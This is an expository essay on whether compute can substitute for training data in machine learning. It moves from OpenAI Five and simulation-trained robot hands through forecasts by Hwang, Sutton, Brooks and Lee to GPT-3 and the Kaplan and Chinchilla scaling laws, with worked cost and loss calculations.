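Both sides in these matches played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 characters and without some items. People also contributed more than they had to AlphaZero:

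- Winning or losing was too rare a signal for a game this long, so the team wrote a reward that also gave credit for such things as collecting resources.
- Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy.
- Engineers modified the network more than twenty times to keep up with new versions of the game and their own changes, without restarting its training.

After the match, OpenAI trained a new network from scratch with the final settings. It used about a fifth of the original compute and won over 98 percent of its games against the version that had beaten OG. Much of the original compute had therefore gone into learning how to set up the training.

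Computer-generated data can still be poor training data. In small experiments on the early part of training, Berner and colleagues found that using the same game experience two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that using it eight times might prevent the system from learning to play competently. Experience from a version of the network only a few minutes out of date also slowed training considerably. Beam's developers could repeat their text, but OpenAI Five needed a constant supply of fresh games, so other machines had to generate games as fast as the GPUs processed them.

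DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached professional level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, still began by learning to imitate human replays. It then played against a league of other versions of itself, some of which trained specifically to beat others. Berner and colleagues note that AlphaStar also used statistics from human replays during training to guide what it built and in what order. OpenAI handled similar decisions with scripts. Both laboratories relied on human knowledge for choices that are hard to discover by trial and error because their benefits appear only much later in a game.

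### Making a simulator good enough

An agent that learns a video game can train in the game itself, so whatever works in training works in the match, but a robot has to act in the real world, which no simulator reproduces exactly. Training the robot in the real world is slow because reinforcement learning often takes hundreds of thousands or millions of attempts, and many early attempts are clumsy enough to break something.

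Engineers had tried to close this "reality gap" by making simulators more accurate. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) instead randomised the scenes in a crude simulator to train a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. Each training picture had random colours and patterns on every surface, random lights, a slightly different camera position and up to ten irrelevant objects. Most of the pictures looked nothing like a real table. The idea of domain randomisation is that if the training pictures vary enough, the network can process real images as one more variation.

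The simulator also supplied labels automatically, since it had placed the object itself. On 480 real photographs of eight simple shapes, the networks' position estimates were off by about 1.5 centimetres on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated pictures. That was accurate enough for a robot to pick objects out of clutter. With enough random textures, the networks did not need pre-training on ImageNet's real photographs.

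*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to physics. A robot arm had to push a puck to a target. At the start of each simulated attempt, the program drew new values for 95 properties, including the puck's friction and the mass of each part of the arm, which ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value. The delay between actions and the sensor noise also varied.

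| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| No randomisation, no memory | 51% | 0% (10 attempts) |
| Randomisation, no memory | 83% | 67% (12 attempts) |
| Randomisation and memory | 91% | 89% (28 attempts) |

A network with memory carries information forward from earlier moments of the same attempt. If the puck slides further than expected, the network can make the next push gentler. Because the physics differed in every attempt, a network that adjusted this way did better in training than one that learned a single fixed routine. The arm still succeeded 91 percent of the time when the researchers attached a bag of potato chips to the bottom of the puck.

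Choosing what to vary in simulation took some insight. When Peng and colleagues kept the delay between actions fixed in training, the success rate on the real robot arm fell to 29 percent. Leaving out sensor noise instead lowered it to 25 percent, while fixing the masses of the arm's parts lowered it only to 64 percent.

### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI attempted a harder task with the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a robot hand with five fingers and 24 joints. The hand had to turn a block in its palm to a target orientation, then repeat this with new targets until it dropped the block or had completed 50. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained the network entirely in simulation, with the same training software as OpenAI Five.

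The median attempt reached all 50 targets in simulation but only 13 on the real hand, where ten attempts ranged from 1 to 50. Training without any randomisation lowered the real hand's median to 0, and training without randomised physics lowered it to 2. An eight-sided prism was harder than the block, with a median of 5. The hand never managed more than a few turns of a ball, perhaps because the team had not varied the settings that affect rolling. Objects sometimes caught on a screw hole that the simulator did not include. The real hand also broke often, and each repair could change how it behaved.

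In 2019 the team moved on to a Rubik's Cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), existing software worked out which turns to make, and the network had to learn how to make them with one hand.

Setting the random ranges by hand had taken months, so the researchers automated it. Training began in a single simulated world based on measurements of the real robot. From time to time, the program set one property to the edge of its current range, for example the lowest gravity so far, and counted how often the network succeeded. It widened the range if the network did well and narrowed it if the network did badly. By the end, gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared, around a true value of 9.8. Automatic randomisation made training harder as the network improved, much as a stronger opponent does in self-play.

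The network trained for several months on 64 Nvidia V100 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 CPU cores each, and gathered about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The researchers tested the real hand by having it scramble a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one. The full sequence took 43 steps, counting face turns and flips of the whole cube. Each version had ten attempts.

| Randomisation | How the system tracked the faces | Average steps completed | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
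|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, several months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Automatic, several months | Cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The sequence was longer than almost any scrambled cube requires. Still, the hand failed most of the time, and it never finished without a special cube that transmitted the positions of its faces. More simulated experience clearly helped, although the longest-trained network also benefited from repeated improvements to the simulator and the network design.

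The block task shows how easily a simulator can stop matching the robot. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the 2018 network on their updated robot, its median fell from 13 targets to 2. Their best network trained with automatic randomisation reached a median of 42 on the same robot, without being tuned specially for the block.

### The cost of a simulated trial and a real one

The 2018 hand project used 6,144 CPU cores and 8 GPUs to produce about two years of simulated practice per hour. If a core costs $0.04 an hour and a GPU $2, the whole system costs $262 an hour. Two years contain 17,520 hours, so an hour of simulated practice costs 1.5 cents, compared with $10 for an hour on a real hand, assuming that figure covers wear, repairs and part of a technician's time.

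An hour of practice with a real hand would cost over 600 times as much as an hour in simulation, but the simulated hand needs many more hours. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the network needed about 3 years of simulated practice to learn the task when the physics stayed the same, and about 100 years with full randomisation. A network practising on a real hand would have only one set of physics to learn, so 3 years is a fair guess at how long it would need.

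| | Real hand | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Practice needed | 3 years (26,280 hours) | 100 years (876,000 hours) |
| Cost per hour of practice | $10 | $0.015 |
| Total cost | $263,000 | $13,100 |
| Time taken | 3 years with one hand | 50 hours |

Simulation is still about 20 times cheaper, because an hour of real practice costs 667 times as much as an hour of simulation, while simulation needs only 33 times as many hours. Simulation is cheaper whenever the first ratio is larger than the second. At these prices, real practice would have to cost less than 50 cents an hour to compete. Cheaper robots narrow the gap, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, lists one at $2,000, but someone still has to supervise and repair them.

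The table leaves out the salaries of the engineers who built and adjusted the simulator. These are a fixed cost, like the design of a custom chip, and a year or two of them could cancel the $250,000 saving on a single task. Building a simulator is worthwhile when a laboratory trains many networks in it, as OpenAI did, or when it cannot wait three years for each result. Cheaper simulation also helps. *DeXtreme* (2022) reports turning objects with a hand that cost a tenth as much, using compute that cost orders of magnitude less.

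### When compute can replace data

Three conditions made these substitutions possible: known rules or a faithful simulator, a result that a program can score, and trials that are easy to repeat. Board games meet all three. AlphaZero's search could compute future positions without error because the rules define exactly what each move does. The robot hand's simulator was only approximately right. Randomisation could make up for errors within the range of variation, but not for a screw hole missing from the simulation. The problem is larger for self-driving cars because the simulator must also reproduce other people's behaviour.

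A program has to receive a score often enough to learn from it. OpenAI rewarded its robot hand for every bit of rotation towards the target, added 5 points for reaching it and took away 20 for dropping the block. Peng and colleagues' program learned from success or failure alone. When a puck missed its target, the program often replayed the attempt as if the place where the puck stopped had been the target, which turned the failure into an example of success. This works only when a program can tell what an attempt achieved. Most writing has no such test, and developers later used this kind of training on language models mainly for work that a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

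The computing time needed for each game varied widely. A game of chess took a few seconds on one chip. OpenAI ran Dota 2 at about half its normal speed because this let it fit slightly more than twice as many games on its machines, so a 45-minute match took about an hour and a half. Berner and colleagues suggested that their method could master any two-team contest if a developer could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once, but few organisations in 2019 could pay for that many.

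## 2018: The forecast that compute would displace data and favour large firms

Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, made his forecast in March 2018, a few months after DeepMind published AlphaZero. He took AlphaZero and early experiments with simulated robots as signs of a wider change in what a company needed to build a machine learning system.

### The argument and its claims

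Hwang wrote that a lack of training data and a shortage of people who could design the systems kept companies out of machine learning. Compute seemed less of an obstacle because companies could increasingly rent it. Data remained expensive in many fields, where copyright or privacy law might restrict its use or a company might have to send out people and sensors to collect it.

Simulation and self-play would remove the data barrier wherever they worked. Meta-learning, which uses machine learning to design networks or learning methods, would lower the barriers of both data and expertise, since the networks it produced could learn from fewer examples and would take less of an expert's time to design. Compute would then matter most, and companies such as Google and Facebook already had plenty of it.

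In Hwang's example, a farm machinery manufacturer might have years of records from its machines, but a technology company with enough compute could simulate the machines instead. The option to simulate would also help the technology company bargain for the records. If an equally good simulator cost $2 million in engineering and $1 million in compute, the technology company would pay no more than $3 million for the records, or $2.5 million if the price of compute halved.

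Hwang's forecast comes down to six claims, most of which he put tentatively:

| | Claim | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulation and self-play replace real-world data in some fields. | Developers in those fields still need large amounts of real data. |
| 2 | In those fields, the price and supply of compute limit progress. | Compute gets cheaper, but progress stalls for lack of something else, such as accurate simulators. |
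| 3 | Firms outside technology lose much of the advantage their data gave them. | Data owners keep rivals out or charge more for access. |
| 4 | Meta-learning should help firms without experts, but in practice strengthens those with experts and chips. | Firms with few specialists build competitive systems. |
| 5 | Other industries rent AI as a service from a few technology companies. | Most firms train their own models, or many suppliers share the market. |
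| 6 | Training stays in a few centres, while inference spreads to devices. | Training spreads widely, or inference stays in data centres. |

Hwang's first claim concerned robotics, financial markets, automated advertising and military drones. He thought simulation would work less well for group social behaviour or ecosystems, where the underlying forces are poorly understood.

The claim about where computing happens (6) was based on what chips could do at the time. FPGAs and custom chips used little power, which suited them to running a trained model in a phone or a camera. Most of them were still poor at training, so Hwang expected training to stay on GPUs in large data centres. A phone that could sort photos by itself would not have to send them to a company's servers. But small, cheap chips would make surveillance easier, and a company could not easily repair a flawed model built into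 a chip it had already sold.

Hwang's prediction that data owners would lose ground (3) depends on meta-learning remaining a tool for specialists (4). If meta-learning let ordinary companies design good networks, a manufacturer could combine its own records with rented compute and sell its own AI products, which would make its data more valuable. Hwang expected meta-learning to remain specialised because the methods still required expertise and a lot of compute.

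### What could make the forecast wrong

Hwang named two lines of research that might reduce the need for compute. One-shot learning aims to train a system from one or a few examples. Transfer learning lets a system apply what it has learned in one field to another. He thought companies worried about their access to chips would have reason to fund such research. He also mentioned federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and share only the changes to the model, as a way to spread training beyond data centres.

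He thought these methods might help only in particular fields. Even if transfer learning worked everywhere, it might not weaken the large firms, because somebody has to train the first model. For *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained an image network at Google on 50 GPUs for two months, then adapted it to locate objects in photographs with 9 GPUs. A company that did only the second step would save most of the compute, but it would depend on whoever had done the first, much as Hwang expected companies to depend on rented AI (5).

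### Why cheaper compute might still favour large firms

Hwang's argument has a gap. If anyone can rent compute, removing the data barrier should help a start-up as much as it helps Google, unless the best systems need more compute than a start-up can afford.

In *AI and compute* (2018), published two months after Hwang's forecast, OpenAI researchers estimated how much compute developers had used to train well-known systems. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law for chips, would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

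The estimates are in petaFLOP/s-days, each equal to a thousand trillion operations a second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. For AlexNet, OpenAI multiplied the GPUs' peak speed by the training time and an assumed utilisation of 33 percent. Counting the network's operations directly gave nearly the same answer.

| System | Training compute (petaFLOP/s-days) |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, image recognition | 0.006 |
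| The original Transformer | 0.089 |
| Neural architecture search, a form of meta-learning | 22–31 |
| A production system for machine translation | 79 |
| AlphaGo Zero | about 1,700 |

OpenAI attributed only part of the growth in compute to better chips, and most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Up to 2016, adding chips to a training run soon brought diminishing returns. Self-play and architecture search, two of the methods that Hwang thought would save data, raised that limit because thousands of chips can run separate games or test separate designs at the same time.

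If compute for the largest runs grows tenfold a year, OpenAI's rounded figure, while the price of an operation halves every two years, the cost of the largest run rises about sevenfold a year. OpenAI believed the biggest runs of 2018 used hardware costing a few million dollars. Starting from $5 million, the hardware would cost $1.8 billion after three years and $1 trillion, then the world's annual hardware budget, after a little over six. OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually slow the trend, but thought it could continue for several more years. If costs rose at close to that rate, cheaper chips would not let small firms keep up with the leaders.

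This growth does not show that compute was replacing data. The translation system in the table learned from a huge collection of text, and OpenAI counted data and new algorithms alongside compute as causes of progress. It focused on compute partly because compute is easy to measure. Its researchers also listed important results that had needed very little compute, such as the Transformer, which used about one twenty-thousandth as much as AlphaGo Zero.

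### Compute or expert knowledge

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a leading reinforcement learning researcher, made a more general case for compute. He argued that researchers plan as if their available compute will never increase, so they build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but within a few years compute becomes much cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it overtake the hand-built ones. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could keep improving this way.

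He cites the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which relied on deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. He also cites a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, in which statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and image recognition, where neural networks replaced features that people had designed.

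Sutton compared compute with expert knowledge, so his essay is mostly relevant to Hwang's claim about meta-learning (4). It gives less support to the idea that compute replaces data, because modern speech recognition, one of his own examples, depends on what he called "huge training sets". He did not forecast which companies would benefit.

A week later the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human knowledge had only moved to another part of the work. People had designed image networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, because learning this from scratch would take far more compute. They also chose and labelled the training data. Brooks cited a network that classified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not make this mistake, because stop signs are red. He thought that collecting enough pictures to teach the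 network about colour would be another way of building in human knowledge.

Sutton and Brooks disagreed mainly about how much the facts mattered. Sutton accepted that image networks have some built-in structure, though far less than earlier programs had. Brooks was right that labels are a form of human knowledge, and Sutton later said something similar about language models. In a September 2025 podcast quoted by Rogers (2026), he said that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

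Brooks also disputed Sutton's assumption that compute would keep getting cheaper, because Moore's law was slowing. He complained that only very large companies could afford to train many of the newest networks. He thus agreed with Hwang that large companies would benefit, but he thought the reliance on compute was a mistake.

### The case for data

Sun and colleagues thought the field was neglecting data. GPUs had become more powerful and networks larger every year since AlexNet, yet researchers still trained on the same million or so ImageNet pictures. Google had 300 million pictures in 18,291 categories. Software had labelled them using web text, links between pages and Google users' behaviour, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

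The researchers trained networks on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million of these pictures and on the full collection. They then adapted each network to COCO, a public test of finding objects in photographs. Scores rose logarithmically, with each tenfold increase in pictures adding about the same number of points. An earlier study had found no further gain in object detection from 100 million photographs, possibly because its networks were too small. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the extra pictures improved a 152-layer network by 3 points and a 50-layer network by only 1.9.

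Since every network made four passes through its pictures, the ones with more data also used more compute. Another of their comparisons helps to separate the two:

| Training pictures | Passes through them | Training steps | COCO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.2 million | 150 | 5 million | 34.5 |
| Google's, 300 million | 1.3 | 12 million | 35.0 |
| Google's, 300 million | 2.6 | 24 million | 36.1 |
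| Google's, 300 million | 4 | 36 million | 36.8 |

Most of the gain over ImageNet came from training longer on the same 300 million images. But the ImageNet network had already been trained on each of its images 150 times and probably had little more to learn from them. The larger dataset made the extra compute useful, so data and compute complemented each other here.

Google later expanded the collection to nearly 3 billion pictures. According to *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), a network trained on the new set outperformed one trained on the old set even before it had seen as many pictures as the old set contained. Up to that point neither network had seen any picture twice, so the improvement probably came from more varied pictures or better labels.

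Hwang cited Sun and colleagues to support his view that compute would remain important. That is a fair reading, but it weakens his claim about data owners (3), because they gain from cheaper chips when data and compute are complements.

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google China, argued that data would decide which companies and countries won. In the Council on Foreign Relations talk *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he said that deep learning was the only real breakthrough in some 60 years of AI research, and that another might not come soon. Ordinary engineers could now apply the known methods, he said, so collecting more data would improve a product more than hiring "three brilliant scientists". He estimated that a Chinese company had three to four times as many users as an American one, and three to four times as much data on each user because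 people in China did so much by phone. By his estimate, this gave the Chinese company a tenfold advantage.

Lee (2017), in *The Real Threat of AI*, also described a feedback loop in which more data makes a better product, which attracts more users, who supply more data. The company's success then attracts talented staff. According to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*, he forecast at New York University that China could overtake the United States in AI for business in as few as two years.

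Sun and colleagues' results support Lee's view that more data helps, but they suggest that a tenfold lead in data is worth only a fixed number of points. A rival with a better method might make up the difference. Lee assumed that no new breakthrough was coming, but he acknowledged that this assumption "may very well be wrong" and that the United States would probably lead if one came.

### Where the forecasts conflict

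Hwang and Lee were partly talking about different fields. Many of Lee's examples, such as advertising, bank loans and face recognition, depend on how particular people behave or look, which is hard to simulate. Hwang's best examples were games and robots. They disagreed directly about machines that move through the real world. Lee expected self-driving cars to improve for years after launch as they gathered data on the road, while Hwang expected simulation to supply much of a robot's practice.

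In *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition*, Hwang (2020) accepted part of Lee's case. He wrote that authoritarian states could collect data more easily, and gave the example of SenseTime, a face-recognition company that gained access to many faces by working with the Chinese government. He urged democracies to fund methods that need less real-world data, including in areas where private companies invested too little. Two years after his forecast, he evidently thought data still mattered and did not expect compute to displace it everywhere without help.

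The success of a company like Google cannot settle the argument, because it had both the pictures and the GPUs. The two views predict different results for companies that have only one of them:

| Company | Hwang's argument | Lee's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Many chips, little data in the field | Enters the field by simulating it | Falls behind rivals that have more users |
| Much data, few chips | Loses its advantage and rents AI from others | Keeps improving as its users supply more data |
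| Plenty of both | Does well | Does well |

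## 2019–2022: Language models make human text essential

From 2019 the biggest advances came in language. Developers could not repeat AlphaZero's approach with language, because no rules determine whether an essay is good. But people had already written an enormous amount of text that a program could learn from.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, say that reinforcement learning had mastered closed problems with one precise reward but had not carried over to open-ended problems in the real world. Human text contained examples of a huge range of tasks, and models trained on it became fairly good at many of them, so most researchers put reinforcement learning aside. Silver and Sutton think the field lost something in the change, because a system that imitates people does not discover new strategies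 for itself, which AlphaZero had done in chess and Go.

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, criticizes the games more strongly. In an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called the years spent on them a "misstep". His own project at OpenAI was an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Random typing and clicking hardly ever earned a reward, so the agent had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of a language model, which he thinks has to come first.

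### Text that supplies its own labels

When a language model learns to predict the next token, the text itself contains the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. The loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. In this example, each word is one token:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
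| Water | boils | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Water boils | at | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Water boils at | 100 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Water boils at 100 | degrees | 0.8 | 0.22 |

The average loss is 1.44, the same as if the model had given every correct token a probability of 24 percent. Training lowers this average. Some knowledge of physics helps in predicting "100", and having followed the plot helps in predicting the last line of a detective story.

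OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, learned from unlabelled text to get around a shortage of labels. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a Transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then adapted it to 12 language tasks with labelled examples. It beat the best earlier systems on nine of them, although many of those systems were designed for the particular task. The labelled sets ranged from a few thousand examples to about 550,000. On one of the smallest, with 2,490 examples, the model scored 56 percent, below an earlier system's 61.7 percent.

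*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) then examined whether a model could do without labelled examples altogether. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on millions of web pages and tested it on questions about a passage. It scored 55 out of 100 without using the test's 127,000 training examples, equalling or beating three of four comparison systems. By May 2020 the best system on this test scored more than 35 points higher. The need for labels had become less of an obstacle, but only because OpenAI had far more ordinary text.

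### Kaplan's scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues measured how a language model's loss falls as its parameters, training data and compute increase. They trained Transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. When nothing else was in short supply, the loss followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in an input cut the loss by the same percentage. Ten times the parameters cut it by 16 percent, ten times the data by 20 percent, and ten times the compute, if used efficiently, by 11 percent.

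"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) calculated how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. It found that bigger models learned more from each token, and that training a model until it stopped improving wasted compute. The best model size for a given amount of compute grew as compute to the power 0.73, while the amount of data grew only as compute to the power 0.27. Under this rule, a developer with 100 times the compute should train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text.

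If this had been right, Hwang's forecast would have held up fairly well for language models. Developers would still have needed text, but progress would have depended mostly on chips, and demand for text would have grown slowly.

### GPT-3 learns from its prompt

OpenAI followed this advice when it built GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, trained on 300 billion tokens. By the rule of six, training took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero.

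GPT-3 could learn a task from examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. If the prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the most likely continuation is that word's French translation. The model did this during the ordinary forward pass, using up to about 100 examples, without any change to its parameters.

Some meta-learning research had trained networks on many small tasks so that they would learn the next one from a few examples. Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3 in the same terms, with an outer loop in which training changes the parameters and an inner loop in which the model adapts to its prompt. Web text is full of small tasks, so nobody had to assemble them. For example, to predict the tenth line of a vocabulary list, a model has to identify what the first nine have in common.

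| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Questions from web searches (Natural Questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |

GPT-3's results were uneven, and it did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another. But scale clearly mattered. On LAMBADA, the examples in the prompt show that the answer must be a single word, and this format raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points but lowered that of the smallest model in the series by almost 20.

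Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training. An experiment in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) suggests that it can do some learning from the prompt. Given a series of numerical examples, GPT-3 predicted the next value at least as well as Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method.

A company could now use a language model for a new task with 20 labelled examples instead of 20,000. Compute had helped replace the labelled data, as Hwang had hoped it would through meta-learning, but so had the hundreds of billions of tokens of general text that OpenAI used.

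### Chinchilla against Gopher

By 2022 several laboratories had trained models larger than GPT-3, most of them on about the same number of tokens, 300 billion. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether this was the best use of the compute. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

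In one set of experiments, the researchers trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed levels of compute. At each level, a model that was too small could not learn enough from the text, and one that was too large was trained on too little text. The best model size, which lay in between, and the best amount of text both grew roughly as the square root of compute. With 100 times the compute, a developer should therefore use a model ten times as large and ten times as much text, which is nearly three times the amount of text that Kaplan's rule called for.

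Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually, and a model does best if the rate reaches its lowest value just as the text runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and measured them partway through, when the rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length, which distorted the comparison between model size and data. Many of their models were also small, with under 100 million parameters.

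DeepMind tested the new rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, its largest model at the time.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| 62 varied tasks (BIG-bench) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
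| Reading questions from high-school exams (RACE-h) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions, with five examples | 24.5% | 31.5% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU exam subjects and worse on four. It also cost much less to run because it was a quarter of the size. Forecasters had expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4 percent, and Chinchilla beat that more than a year early with no more training compute than Gopher.

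The comparison was imperfect. DeepMind also changed the procedure that updates the parameters, which helped a little, and the larger collection of text may have contained more of the test questions. Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to the tests where they thought such leakage was most likely. They also made only one such comparison, at nearly 200 times the compute of their largest fixed-compute experiments. Still, the gains were large and appeared on almost every kind of test.

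### The best balance of model size and data

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data.

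The best balance follows from this formula and the rule that compute, C, equals 6 × N × D:

1. With C fixed, a model 1 percent larger has to train on about 1 percent fewer tokens.
2. The larger model cuts the size penalty by α percent, and the lost tokens raise the data penalty by β percent.
3. At the best balance the two changes cancel out, so α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.
4. Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives **N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))** and **D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))**, where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

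If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and the model and its data should grow at the same rate.

The constants DeepMind first published did not fit its own results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and the loss from the dot's colour. They then refitted the formula.

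| | DeepMind's fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 |
| N grows as compute to the power | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| D grows as compute to the power | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Best model for Gopher's compute | 40 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 72 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |
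| Tokens per parameter | 59 | 18 |

DeepMind's fitting program had stopped before it found the best values because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The paper had also rounded β to 0.28, which changed the data penalty by about 13 percent for a typical run. The corrected formula agrees with DeepMind's other two methods and with the Chinchilla model, so the mistakes did not affect the main finding.

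The corrected constants show what was wrong with Gopher:

| | E | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.8172 | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| Chinchilla | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |

Gopher's data penalty was more than twice its size penalty, so DeepMind had spent its compute on parameters when the model needed text.

The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter has held up fairly well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) counted parameters in three ways and found a ratio of about 20 each time. The ratio is less certain when extrapolated to larger runs. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. They also cite a study in which better text lowered the best ratio. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), which reviews more than 50 papers, warns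 that choices in training and curve fitting can lead to quite different scaling laws.

### How much compute makes up for lost data?

Suppose a developer wants to match Chinchilla's loss with half the text. Under the corrected formula, halving the tokens multiplies the data penalty by 2^0.3658, or 1.29, raising it from 0.0752 to 0.0969. The size penalty then has to fall from 0.0815 to 0.0598, which requires a model 2.4 times as large. This model processes half as many tokens, so training takes 1.2 times the compute.

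| Training tokens | Parameters needed | Training compute (Chinchilla = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 70 billion | 1 |
| 700 billion | 170 billion | 1.2 |
| 350 billion | 1 trillion | 3.7 |
| 200 billion | 610 trillion | about 1,200 |
| 175 billion | No size is enough | No amount is enough |

The first halving of the data requires little extra training compute, although the developer then has to run a model 2.4 times larger for every user. The second halving requires much more training compute. Below about 190 billion tokens, the data penalty alone exceeds Chinchilla's two penalties combined, so even an infinitely large model would do worse than Chinchilla.

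The lower rows are extrapolations, and probably optimistic. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because the formula fitted them badly, and some of the large models in that group had much higher losses than others with similar compute. The formula also adds the two penalties together, whereas *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which they interact. That law usually predicts losses more accurately, so the exact cut-off could be different. The table also assumes that the developer uses each token once, but repeating text or generating more can stretch a limited supply.

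Compute could therefore replace text only up to a point. When compute became cheaper, the best response was to use more of both, with about three times as much text for ten times the compute. Data and compute were mainly complements, in the economic sense, for language models, contrary to a simple reading of Hwang's forecast.

Later developers used even more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The rule minimises training compute, but a company that expects many users also wants a small model that takes less compute to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, which trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, or about 15 trillion tokens in total. That is ten times Chinchilla's total, for a model about a ninth of the size.

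### Free text and scarce chips

Hwang's defenders can fairly reply that most of the text was on the open web, where any developer could collect it. If everyone has the same data, the firm with the most chips still wins, even though compute has not replaced data.

Sastry and colleagues point out that any number of developers can copy and use the same data at once, but a chip can do only one developer's work at a time, and its owner can keep others from using it. For example, 60 percent of GPT-3's training mix came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. After OpenAI filtered the archive, the text took up 570 GB, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Microsoft supplied the cluster for training, and training on the full mix would have kept 1,000 Nvidia V100 chips busy for about 100 days at 30 percent of their peak speed.

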